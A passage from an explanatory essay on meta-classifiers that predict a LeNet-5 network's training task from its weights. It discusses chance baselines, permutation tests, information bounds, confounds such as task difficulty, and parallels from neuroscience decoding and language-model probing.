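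Another possibility is that a few columns are far more informative than the rest. XGBoost normally examines every column at each split, while a random forest with scikit-learn's standard settings examines a random selection of only the square root of the number of columns, here 302 out of 91,481. The random forest would therefore have a 0.3% chance of considering any particular column, such as the output bias, at a given split. If the useful information were concentrated in the output bias and some of the 84 weights next to it, XGBoost would find it easily and random forest would mostly miss it. Kurtenbach and Shamir also measured the largest differences between tasks in the last layer. But they do not report the settings of either method, so this explanation is a guess.

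A third reading is that the networks shared their starting weights, so each column had the same meaning across networks and trees could use the columns directly. Logistic regression should then have worked too, as linear classifiers do on networks with a shared ancestor. Its failure is some evidence that the networks started from independent weights, unless it was just a fitting problem.

Logistic regression may well have fitted noise. With 7,000 examples and 91,481 inputs, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Countless sets of coefficients do this equally well, and most of them are useless on new networks. The scores are consistent with this. A classifier that gave every network the same label would have an average recall of 0.10 but an average precision of only 0.01. Logistic regression had 0.10 for both, so it spread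 its answers over the tasks and was right no more often than random guessing. Naive Bayes is less vulnerable to fitting noise because it estimates each input's effect separately instead of fitting all the coefficients together.

Logistic regression also failed for Eilertsen and colleagues, under much easier conditions. They summarised each network by statistics such as the mean, variance and percentiles of its weights. Logistic regression on features of this kind did no better than random guessing. Yet a linear support vector machine, which also relies on a weighted sum, identified the dataset and several other training choices well when given 480 such statistics, computed separately for each layer and type of weight. A linear method could evidently use the information, so logistic regression probably failed because of how they fitted it. Their result also shows that a linear classifier can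 make good use of the spread of the weights when the spread is supplied as a separate feature.

Symmetry and overfitting are compatible explanations. Symmetry limits what a linear classifier could achieve even with unlimited data, and overfitting may have kept this one from reaching that limit. Kurtenbach and Shamir do not state whether their support vector machine was linear, so its 25% result doesn't help separate the two explanations. A common non-linear version uses distances between networks, which depend partly on the sum of all the squared weights, so it would have had some information about the spread of the weights.

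### Experiments that would settle it

All of these explanations make predictions that anyone could check on the public collection without training a single new network.

The most direct check is to run Naive Bayes with separate means for each task but shared variances, which makes it a linear classifier that is not fitted jointly. If its accuracy drops from 72% to near 10%, Naive Bayes was relying on differences in variance between tasks. If its accuracy stays high, the means are informative, and logistic regression failed because of how it was fitted.

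Another test is to keep only the mean and variance of each group of weights, which leaves 269 numbers per network. With 7,000 examples, a classifier has enough data for 269 inputs, and it could learn how much networks of the same task vary, which Naive Bayes ignores. If the symmetry account is right, this classifier should match 72% and quite possibly beat it. A much lower score would mean that particular columns carry information that the groups do not, which would suggest shared starting weights. Applying a different random hidden-unit permutation to each network would test the same thing, because with independent starts the accuracy of Naive Bayes should hardly change. Logistic regression on just the 134 group sums and the output bias would show how much a linear classifier can achieve when it has enough examples.

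Finally, rerunning all six classifiers without the output bias would show how much each relies on it. The mean of this bias may differ between tasks even if every other parameter's mean is zero. It is column 91,397 if every layer lists its biases first, as the first layer does in the sample row on *Neural Networks Dataset for Hypernetworks Research*. Naive Bayes should lose little accuracy if its evidence is spread over tens of thousands of weights. A sharp fall for XGBoost would mean that much of its 69% accuracy came from this one parameter.

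## What counts as chance

Every comparison so far has used 10% as chance accuracy. That is correct for ten equally common tasks, but "chance" can mean several baselines, which don't always give the same figure.

The chance level is the accuracy expected of a classifier that has no information about the label of the particular network it is classifying. Such a classifier may still use information about how common each label is or how the experimenter divided the data. How much this raises its accuracy depends on the design of the experiment.

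### Baselines that share the name

Guessing uniformly among m labels is right 1/m of the time on average, whatever the mix of labels. Always naming the most common label does at least as well. If 40% of the networks in a collection were church detectors, answering "church" every time would score 40% without using the weights at all. A meta-classifier that scored 35% would do worse than that.

For problems with two labels, *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) extends this idea to other measures of performance. Its baseline labels a random subset of the examples positive, with the subset's size chosen to give the best expected score. The paper includes a proof that no other method that ignores the inputs does better when averaged over the possible orders of the examples. It also includes a warning that an accuracy of 90% may be no better than always answering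 "no".

Always answering "no" would score about 90% on the tasks given to Kurtenbach and Shamir's target networks. The networks' average accuracy is 91.5%, barely above that baseline, and the gas-pump detectors, at 89.2%, are probably below it. The meta-classifier's accuracy is lower, at 72%, but much further above chance.

With 1,000 networks per task, guessing uniformly and always naming the most common label both score about 10%. If Kurtenbach and Shamir split the networks purely at random, the most common task in the training set will have slightly more than 700 networks there and therefore fewer than 300 in the test set. Always naming that task would then score about 9.3%.

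That gap is trivial, but other designs can make it enormous. Researchers with little data often use leave-one-out cross-validation, training on all the examples but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each example. Suppose there are ten networks, five trained on churches and five on golf balls. Holding out a church network leaves four church networks and five golf-ball networks. A rule that always predicts the rarer label in its training set is therefore right every time without using the weights, and a rule that always predicts the more common label is wrong every time.

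Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed that ordinary classifiers have this problem too. They generated random inputs with random labels and scored classifiers by the probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one, which should be 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, because with nothing to learn it predicts the average label in its training set. Random forests were less affected, at 0.48.

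Training the same classifier on shuffled labels gives a baseline that includes such effects. The split, tuning and scoring stay the same, so the baseline shows how accurate the full procedure is when the labels are unrelated to the weights.

A different kind of baseline is a classifier that gets everything except the weights, which might include a network's file name, its place in the collection or the wording of the question. Its accuracy shows how much of the score is available without the weights. In the LeNet-5 collection, the names contain the answers, as in "church_649", so a classifier that saw them could score 100%. The names do no harm as long as they stay out of the table. The risk is greater when a language model reads the weights as text alongside other information, and some researchers who tried this in 2026 included a control without weights.

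### Shuffling the labels

A single run on shuffled labels gives one number, which may be high or low by luck. A permutation test uses many runs. (It permutes labels, and has nothing to do with hidden-unit permutations.) Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a way to check whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. For a meta-classifier it works like this:

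1. Train and test the meta-classifier with the true labels, and record its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels among the networks. Every network keeps its weights, and the number of networks with each label stays the same.
3. Train a new meta-classifier from scratch on the shuffled labels, repeating every step of the original procedure, and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 99.
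5. Count the shuffled runs that did at least as well as the true labels, and compute

> p = (1 + number of shuffled runs at least as accurate) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

If the labels were unrelated to the weights, the run with the true labels would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100 runs, the other 99 of which use shuffled labels. It would rank first 1% of the time, so if it beats all 99 shuffled runs, p is 0.01.

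The test needs no formula for how accuracies vary, but it is slow because each shuffle needs its own training run. With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, however good the classifier is. Kurtenbach and Shamir report p below 0.00001, which would take at least 100,000 shuffles. They don't name their test, but it was probably a quicker calculation.

In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) explain both methods to neuroscientists, who often have few recordings to classify. They trained several kinds of classifier on pure noise and found that with small samples, accuracy on two classes could reach 70% or more. According to their table of thresholds, accuracy on 20 test examples from two classes must exceed 70% to be significant at the 5% level. With 500 examples, the threshold is 53.6%.

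They also classified real brain recordings made before the stimulus appeared, which cannot contain a response to it. The equivalent for weights is to classify networks before they are trained. Researchers also used this control with language models in 2026.

### The calculation for 3,000 networks

The quicker method treats every test network as an independent guess. A classifier at chance is right with probability 1/c for c equally likely labels, so the probability of at least z correct answers among n is

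> P(at least z correct) = Σ_{i=z..n} C(n, i) (1/c)^i (1 − 1/c)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i networks out of n. For 3,000 test networks and ten tasks, a classifier at chance gets 300 right on average. The standard deviation of its accuracy is

> √(0.1 × 0.9 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0055

or 0.55 percentage points. An accuracy of 72% is 113 standard deviations above chance. Luck is not a serious explanation, and the exact p-value has more than 1,400 zeros after the decimal point.

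But "p < 0.00001" does not describe how well the classifier works, because very different results pass the same threshold:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | p-value | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.000009 | 35% to 93% |
| 375 of 3,000 | 12.5% | 0.000006 | 11.3% to 13.7% |
| 2,160 of 3,000 | 72% | below 10^−1,400 | 70.4% to 73.6% |

The classifier in the middle row is right one time in eight, compared with one time in ten by chance, which would be of little use. With about 66,000 test networks, even 10.5% accuracy would be statistically significant. A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the number of test networks, so a tiny p-value may only mean that the test set was large.

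The confidence interval is more informative. It extends 1.6 points either side of the 72%, or about 2.3 if Kurtenbach and Shamir kept half of the 3,000 networks for validation and scored only the rest. Naive Bayes's three-point lead over XGBoost is harder to judge. Their intervals overlap slightly, but both classifiers were tested on the same networks, so the proper test compares how many networks each got right that the other got wrong. Kurtenbach and Shamir do not publish those counts.

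### From accuracy to information

Accuracy is also hard to compare across problems, since 72% is further above chance with ten equally likely labels than with two. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of ten equally likely tasks takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

Fano's inequality gives the least information that a classifier's answers must carry about the label, given its error rate e. For ten equally common tasks it is

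> information ≥ log₂ 10 − H(e) − e log₂ 9
>
> where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the two subtracted terms. Suppose someone knows the classifier's answer and wants to find the true label. They can first ask whether the answer is right, which resolves H(e) bits of uncertainty. In the share e of cases where it is wrong, choosing among the nine remaining labels takes at most log₂ 9 bits.

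Naive Bayes has an error rate of 0.28, so H(e) is 0.855 and e log₂ 9 is 0.888, which leaves 1.58 bits. Here are the values for all six meta-classifiers:

| Meta-classifier | Accuracy | Least information, out of 3.32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 72% | 1.58 |
| XGBoost | 69% | 1.45 |
| Random forest | 49% | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine | 25% | 0.13 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 19% | 0.05 |
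| Logistic regression | 10% | 0 |

An accuracy of 12.5%, for all its impressive p-value, guarantees only about 0.005 bits.

These figures are minimums, reached when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Suppose the ten tasks formed five pairs, such as garbage truck and gas pump, and Naive Bayes always found the right pair but picked the right member only 72% of the time. Its accuracy would still be 72%, but its answers would carry 2.47 bits. Calculating how far, if at all, the actual figure exceeds the 1.58-bit minimum would require the confusion matrix, which is missing.

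A classifier computes its answer from the weights, so the answer cannot contain more information about the label than the weights do. Scarlett and Cevher call this the data processing inequality. The 1.58 bits from Naive Bayes are therefore a lower limit on the information about the label in the weights, whichever classifier one uses afterwards. The zero from logistic regression is also a lower limit, but an uninformative one, because the amount of information can never be negative.

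A classifier can have an accuracy of 0% even when its outputs contain all the information needed to identify the task. If it recognises every task but always gives the next label in the list, anyone who notices the pattern can recover every correct label. Showing that the weights of a population of networks contain no information about a label would take an argument that covers all possible classifiers. A failed experiment cannot rule out success even for a restricted family, such as linear classifiers, though a symmetry argument sometimes can.

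### What breaks the calculation

The binomial formula assumes that the test examples are independent. Suppose that 3,000 test examples were 20 snapshots each of 150 networks, as in a collection like that of Eilertsen and colleagues, and that the classifier gave the same answer for every snapshot of a network. It would then be making only 150 independent guesses, and the standard deviation under chance would be 2.4 points instead of 0.55. An accuracy of 12.5% would be unremarkable. A permutation test has the same problem unless it shuffles labels between whole networks, so that all snapshots of a network get the same label.

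Kurtenbach and Shamir trained their networks separately, but the networks share training pictures. The interval of 1.6 points covers the variation expected from training other networks on the same pictures. It doesn't cover the choice of pictures, because there is only one collection of churches. Training the classifier on networks trained with one half of the churches and testing it on networks trained with the other half would begin to address this.

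Shared seeds would be a bigger problem if they corresponded to the tasks. If all the church networks started from one set of weights and all the golf-ball networks from another, a meta-classifier could identify the task by recognising the starting weights. A permutation test would not detect this. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the starting weights, so accuracy would still be much higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones. The test would correctly show that the label can be decoded from the weights, but it would not show what makes this possible.

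Trying many classifiers and reporting the best also raises the score that luck can produce. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best of t classifiers with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, the probability that the best of t gets at most k right is F(k)^t, which gives the expected best score. With 100 examples and two labels, ten tries raise the baseline from 50% to 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno applied this to language models, scoring each by the best of 200 prompts per task. Of 255 results above the ordinary baseline, 56 failed to beat the stronger one.

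Picking the best of several scores inflates accuracy much less when the test set is large. If six classifiers guess at random on 3,000 networks, the expected best score is about 10.7%. A thousand tries would raise it only to about 11.8%, so a random search over settings cannot by itself explain the multilayer perceptron's 19%.

The formula accounts for luck, but not for procedures that let a classifier learn from the test labels. For example, someone might use all 10,000 networks to pick the few hundred columns that differ most between tasks, and only then split off a test set. With 91,481 columns to choose from, some would fit the test labels by accident, so the classifier could score well above 10% even on pure noise. There is no sign that Kurtenbach and Shamir did this. A permutation test would expose the problem if each shuffled run repeated the column selection.

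### An exact test for a shared ancestor

For a different question about weights, researchers can work out what results to expect by chance without retraining any models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ask whether two models started from independent random weights or share an ancestor, as when one company fine-tunes (trains further) another's model. They count two models with independent starts as independent even if both were trained on the same data.

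The test relies on the same symmetry that limits linear classifiers, which is that a trained model and a copy with its hidden units reordered are equally likely outcomes of training. Zhu and colleagues make 99 copies of model A with randomly reordered units, then measure how close A and each copy are to model B. If the two models are independent, the order of A's units is unrelated to the order of B's, so A is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. If B descends from A, units in the same position still resemble each other, so A is closer to B than the reordered copies are. The p-value comes from A's rank, as in the shuffled-label test, but each new copy requires only a reordering.

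They tried this on 21 public language models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 pairs with a shared ancestor got the lowest possible p-value, 0.01. A faster version matches each hidden unit of one model to its most similar counterpart in the other and checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. It gave p-values too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent. Llemma, one of the models it linked to its ancestor, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third as many as the original model was trained on.

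Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data, but from different random starts and with the data in a different order. At four points during training, their three tests with exact p-values gave results between 0.06 and 0.93, with no sign of dependence. A meta-classifier that recognises training data should put these two models in the same class. The independence test is meant to distinguish such a pair from related models, and its p-values are exact because it tests only whether the models' random starts were independent.

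The guarantee holds only if training treats all hidden units alike, and it covers false alarms but not misses. Someone can hide a model's origin from the test by reordering its hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues also give a version that aligns the units first. This version has no exact p-value, though its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as p-values should be.

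The exact test could also help supply the information about starting weights that the LeNet-5 study lacks, which is the study's most serious gap. Anyone could reorder the 120 third-layer filters of one network in the public collection and check whether their original order is unusually close to another network's. Low p-values for many pairs would mean that the networks share starting weights. P-values that aren't unusually low would suggest independent starts, unless 25 epochs of training erased the resemblance.

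## What the classifier may be reading instead of the task

Shared starting weights are one way for a meta-classifier to name a network's training task without picking up anything about the task itself, and there are others. The step from "the label is decodable" to "the classifier reads what the task is about" needs four premises:

1. The weights carry information about the label.
2. That information comes from the task, and not from an accident of how the experimenters ran the training.
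3. It concerns the subject of the task, such as what churches look like, and not a side effect, such as how hard churches are to detect.
4. The meta-classifier uses this information, and not something else in the weights that happens to go with the label.

The 72% accuracy that Kurtenbach and Shamir report establishes the first premise but gives little support to the others, because training rewards a classifier for predicting labels correctly, whatever information it uses.

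### Accidents of the experiment

Ten thousand training runs leave plenty of room for the tasks to differ in ways that nobody intended. Each property in this table could act as a confound, letting a meta-classifier succeed without reading what the task is about:

| Property | How it could mark the weights | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trained networks can still resemble their start | Draw a fresh seed for every network, or use the same seeds for every task |
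| Number of training steps | Weights tend to drift further in a longer run | Fix the number of steps as well as the number of epochs |
| Amount of data | A larger share of target pictures pushes the output bias up | Use the same numbers of pictures for every task |
| Preprocessing | Brighter or rescaled pictures change the first layer | Prepare all pictures with the same program |
| Hardware or batch of runs | Machines may have different software or settings | Shuffle the jobs before assigning them to machines |

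Every network trained for 25 epochs, but the number of training steps also depends on the number of pictures, which is unreported. Target pictures made up 9–10% of each training set, and even that small variation could matter if the share depended on the task. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, a network that has learned nothing about the pictures does best by giving each one the same probability, equal to the share of targets. Its output before conversion to a probability is then log(0.09 / 0.91) = −2.31 for a share of 9%, and log(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20 for 10%. Networks trained on a task with consistently fewer target pictures could therefore end up with a lower output bias.

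The cluster had six processor models and 96 graphics cards, and Kurtenbach and Shamir do not state which tasks ran where. Hardware is probably the least serious concern. Tiny differences in arithmetic can lead two runs to different weights, but there is no reason for a thousand such deviations to shift the weights in the same direction. A batch of runs with a different step size would be much easier to recognise.

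Randomising prevents most of these problems with almost no extra work, but matching is trickier. Suppose an experimenter uses the same 1,000 seeds for each of the ten tasks, so that the seed carries no information about the task in the whole collection. A random split into training and test sets upsets this balance. If the church network with seed 17 is in the test set, the training set contains seed 17 only with other tasks. A classifier that recognises starting weights would learn that seed 17 is paired with any task except churches, and could score below chance.

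Brain researchers have met the same problem in decoding, where they train classifiers to tell from a scan what a person was seeing or doing. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with two conditions, A and B, and four runs. A comes first in two of the runs and B in the other two. Suppose the measurement depends only on the order, with 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second. The averages for A and B are then equal. But holding out a run in which A came first leaves 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B, with averages of 16.7 and 13.3. The held-out A measurement, 10, is closer to B's average, and the held-out B measurement, 20, is closer to A's. The classifier gets both wrong whichever run is held out, so its accuracy is 0%.

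For the networks, the remedy is to keep all ten that share a seed on the same side of the split. Holding out whole conditions also tests for confounds that nobody prevented. If accuracy drops on networks from machines that were absent from the training set, the classifier was relying on the machine. If each task ran on its own machine, this test is impossible. No analysis can then separate task from machine, and someone has to train new networks.

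### Some tasks are much harder than others

No amount of shuffling removes differences in difficulty, because the tasks themselves cause them. The ten groups of detectors differ enormously in recall, the share of target pictures they find:

| Task | Average recall | Lowest to highest recall | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0.587 | 0.478–0.672 | 94.2% |
| Parachute | 0.532 | 0.313–0.674 | 93.7% |
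| Cassette player | 0.408 | 0.272–0.569 | 92.8% |
| Garbage truck | 0.395 | 0.193–0.584 | 91.7% |
| English springer | 0.315 | 0.134–0.496 | 91.1% |
| Church | 0.301 | 0.134–0.438 | 91.1% |
| Golf ball | 0.298 | 0.128–0.434 | 91.2% |
| French horn | 0.186 | 0.008–0.353 | 90.0% |
| Gas pump | 0.151 | 0.062–0.234 | 89.2% |
| Chain saw | 0.068 | 0.008–0.127 | 90.3% |

The worst of the thousand tench detectors finds 48% of the tench, while the best chain-saw detector finds 13% of the chain saws. Kurtenbach and Shamir give ranges for this measure, called recall, and for accuracy, precision and F1. For 19 of the 45 pairs of tasks, the ranges for at least one of the four measures do not overlap.

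The accuracies look much more alike, because about 90% of the pictures do not show the target. The exact share of targets in the test pictures follows from the other figures. A detector's errors are the targets it misses plus its false alarms, which gives

> share of targets = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

The averages imply that about 9.9% of examples are chain saws, 10.1% are French horns and 10.7% are gas pumps. A detector that always answered "no" would therefore score about 90.1%, 89.9% and 89.3% on these tasks. The trained networks average 90.3%, 90.0% and 89.2%.

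A meta-classifier might well be able to detect such differences. Naive Bayes appears to rely on the spread of the weights, which may depend on how much a network has learned. A network with little to learn might keep its weights close to their starting values, or it might memorise its training pictures and end up with unusually large weights. Either pattern would help a classifier tell hard tasks from easy ones. Unterthiner and colleagues successfully predicted accuracy from summary statistics of the weights, which makes this somewhat more plausible.

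Whether difficulty counts as a confound depends on what the classifier is for. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation. Their example is a 2006 competition to predict from brain scans how people experienced scenes in a film. Many of the locations the winning classifier used were in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, so it may have been picking up head movements. That is fine for prediction as long as people keep moving their heads in the same way, but Hebart and Baker argue that head movement is a confound for interpretation even if it always accompanies the experience.

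By the same reasoning, relying on task difficulty is fine for someone who only wants to sort more networks from the LeNet-5 collection, but it is a problem for anyone who concludes that the weights show what a church detector looks for.

### A baseline made of performance figures

The missing baseline is a classifier that predicts the training task from each target network's performance alone. Görgen and colleagues recommend this kind of check for brain scans. If the main analysis trains a classifier on brain activity, they train the same classifier on the suspected confound, such as reaction times. They use the same method because a different one can miss the confound. In their example with two conditions, an ordinary comparison of average reaction times shows no difference, which wrongly suggests that reaction times are not a confound.

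For the LeNet-5 collection, this means running Naive Bayes on every network's recall and false-alarm rate, with the same split into training and test sets. Accuracy and precision are best left out because, together with recall, they determine the share of targets in the test pictures. That share seems to range from about 9% for cassette players to nearly 11% for gas pumps, so a flexible classifier could identify some tasks from it alone. Recall should also be rounded, because the number of target pictures can be inferred from its full decimals. Kurtenbach and Shamir publish performance figures only by task, but anyone could compute them for each network by running the public networks on the test pictures.

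The published ranges allow a rough estimate of how often recall alone would identify a network's task. The lowest and highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve are typically about 6.5 standard deviations apart, so the tench detectors' recall has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If we estimate the spread this way for all ten tasks and always choose the task under which a given recall is most likely, we are right about 52% of the time. The recalls may not follow bell curves, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. Recall alone would thus do about as well as the random forest did with 91,481 numbers per network, and adding the false-alarm rate could raise the score further.

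If the actual baseline reached 72%, difficulty could explain all of Naive Bayes's accuracy. That would not prove that the classifier relies on difficulty, since it might be using something else that works equally well.

A baseline of 52% would show that the weights contain information about the task beyond the measured recall, because otherwise no classifier of weights could beat the best classifier of recall. But that information need not be about churches or golf balls. Recall on a few hundred test pictures is a rough measure of how much a network has learned, and the weights may reflect that amount more precisely.

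Three tasks in the collection allow a better test because they are almost equally hard. Church, golf-ball and English springer detectors have average recalls of 0.301, 0.298 and 0.315, and their average accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other. On these three tasks, the recall-only method would be right about 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. If Naive Bayes still separates them well, difficulty as measured by recall cannot be the main reason.

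The pattern of mistakes would also help show whether the classifier detects the task's subject or only its difficulty, but Kurtenbach and Shamir left out the confusion matrix. The recall-only method would identify about 97% of chain-saw networks, 88% of tench networks and 85% of gas-pump networks, but only about 7% of garbage-truck networks. It would mistake most of the garbage-truck networks for networks trained on something of similar difficulty, such as cassette players. A classifier that detects the subject should instead confuse things that look alike.

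An experimenter could also set the two clues against each other by stopping the training of some tench detectors early, so that they find only 7% of the tench. These detectors would then go to the meta-classifier trained on the original collection. If it labels them "chain saw", it was probably relying on how much they had learned. A label of "tench" would be good evidence that it uses something specific to tench. Short training also changes weights in other ways, so the experiment should include chain-saw detectors improved with extra data.

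Even a classifier that passed all these tests might not detect exactly what its label suggests. Pictures of parachutes usually contain a lot of sky, and much of a parachute detector's high recall may come from the sky. The detector's weights could then reveal that it relies on blue backgrounds, which would be information about the content of the training data but not about parachutes.

### Right about the training, misleading about the ability

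If the meta-classifier outputs "chain saw" for one of the chain-saw networks, it has correctly identified the training task, but anyone who concluded from this that the network can detect chain saws would be badly wrong.

These networks have still learned something about what a chain saw looks like. Only about a tenth of the pictures show one, but the networks' precision averages 0.58, meaning that more than half of their "yes" answers are right. However, they answer "yes" to only about 1% of pictures, so neither the label "chain saw" nor "failed detector" describes their behaviour well.

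If the meta-classifier relies on difficulty, it would label chain-saw networks correctly because they have learned their task poorly. A chain-saw detector that worked well would be atypical, and the meta-classifier might label it a tench or parachute detector.

### The dispute over decoding in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for years about what successful decoding shows, and task difficulty was one of the issues that started the debate. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that common decoding methods let in confounds that the older analysis of average activity removes. If half the participants find task A harder and the other half find task B harder, the effect of difficulty cancels out in the group average. But a classifier trained separately for each person can use a difference in difficulty in either direction, so the difference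 raises accuracy for everyone. Todd and colleagues do not dispute that a brain region can predict a behaviour, as a passage quoted in Discover Magazine's *fMRI More Voxels More Problems* shows, but they object to concluding from this that the region represents a particular kind of information.

Difficulty alone can change patterns of brain activity. In *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal*, people judged the direction of moving stimuli, and the experimenters varied only how far apart the directions were. Average activity in seven visual regions showed no effect of difficulty, but the detailed patterns of activity were more alike within a difficulty level than between levels.

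Researchers now often check for this, with tests of varying quality. *Representations of time in human frontoparietal cortex* reports that decoding worked no better in people whose performance varied more between conditions, but the confidence intervals for those correlations extend to 1, so they don't rule out a strong relationship. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* uses a more direct control. It removes the part of the result that reaction times can predict and reports that the rest survives. Subtracting the effect of recall from every weight in the same way would remove only the effect on the average weight. Hebart and Baker point out that a classifier can succeed on differences in variability alone, and variability is the main suspected confound for the LeNet-5 networks.

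Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, attack the inference itself. They call it the decoder's dictum: if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents. In their reconstruction, the dictum rests on these assumptions:

- Successful decoding reveals information that is present in the activity.
- If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be some way to decode it.
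- A representation is a state that carries information in a form the brain can use.
- A simple linear classifier works enough like the brain's own reading of its signals to stand in for it.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. Linear classifiers, though simple, are "informationally greedy" and will use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their best example is the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists know a good deal about how cells encode the orientation of lines. Classifiers can decode orientation from scans of this area, but there are at least three competing explanations of how, and some involve little more than quirks in how the scanner samples the cortex. So even when the brain represents the decoded information, the classifier may be getting it from another source.

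High accuracy does not justify the dictum either. In one experiment they cite, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from an area that specialises in motion. Failure to decode information is no better as evidence that the information is absent. Researchers could not decode whose face a monkey saw from scans of some face-sensitive areas, although recordings from single cells there show that these areas strongly represent this information.

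*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a similar point with a simulation. It decodes the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form, which works because each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number. This doesn't show that the system stores its numbers in binary. In the LeNet-5 collection, tasks correspond more loosely to levels of difficulty, but a classifier could still use that correspondence to predict "chain saw" when the weights show that a network has learned very little.

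Defenders of decoding reply that information is worth finding even if nobody yet knows whether the brain uses it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) describe decoding as an intuitive and compelling demonstration that information is present, and as a way to find out what other neurons might be able to use. They also accept that a classifier that infers the stimulus from brain activity is not a model of what the brain does. Ritchie and colleagues would keep decoding, but they want researchers to add evidence from behaviour and to show more than a bare correlation with it. For instance, in two studies they cite, people responded faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary between two categories, as a standard theory of decision-making predicts.

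Both sides therefore accept decoding as evidence that information is present, which is as far as the 72% goes for the LeNet-5 networks.

Brain areas pass signals to one another, so it makes sense to ask whether another area reads the information decoded from one of them. A network has no part that reads its weights as a list or measures their spread. It only multiplies by them, so the question is whether its behaviour depends on the property that the meta-classifier uses. Sometimes this can be tested directly. If the hidden units use ReLU, an experimenter can double the bias and all the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out of it. This changes the spread of the network's weights but leaves its outputs exactly the same. If the meta-classifier's answer changes from "church" to "golf ball", the meta-classifier was relying on something that doesn't affect what the network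 does.

### Control tasks

A similar dispute exists in research on language models, where the classifier is called a probe and its input is a model's internal activations as it processes text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn the task on its own, with little help from the model. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech.

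Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs. Grammar is useless here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
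| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can also learn nearly any arbitrary assignment of tags, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make individual words easier to recognise.

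Later work has questioned the method but not the concern behind it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that the control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. The score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, which undermines its use as a measure of the probe alone. Selectivity nevertheless remains a standard idea, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of AI models, still presents it as the baseline for probes.

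Memorisation of this kind is less of a danger for a meta-classifier, because every network in the test set is new. But a control task can also show which irrelevant properties a classifier can detect. For example, one could use only the 1,000 church networks and train the same Naive Bayes classifier to predict whether each network's recall is above or below the median. These networks all have the same subject, so the classifier cannot use subject to make the prediction. If it does no better than 50%, it is much less likely to be recognising tasks by their difficulty. If it is right 90% of the time, it can infer from the weights how well a network has learned its task, and difficulty becomes a serious explanation for much of the 72%.

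## Classifiers built for neurons without a fixed order

If the LeNet-5 networks started from independent random weights, Naive Bayes in effect reduces each of them to 269 numbers, which leave out which unit connects to which. In the earlier example with two hidden units, swapping the input weights and biases but not the output weights changes the network's output but not any sum over a group of interchangeable weights. A meta-classifier that uses the connections between units needs another way to handle the units' arbitrary order, and researchers have tried several.

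### Networks that each store one picture

Most comparisons of these methods use implicit neural representations, which are small networks that each encode a single image. Each network is trained to output the colour at a point in its image, given the point's coordinates. The meta-classifier then predicts from the weights what the image shows, such as the digit in an MNIST image.

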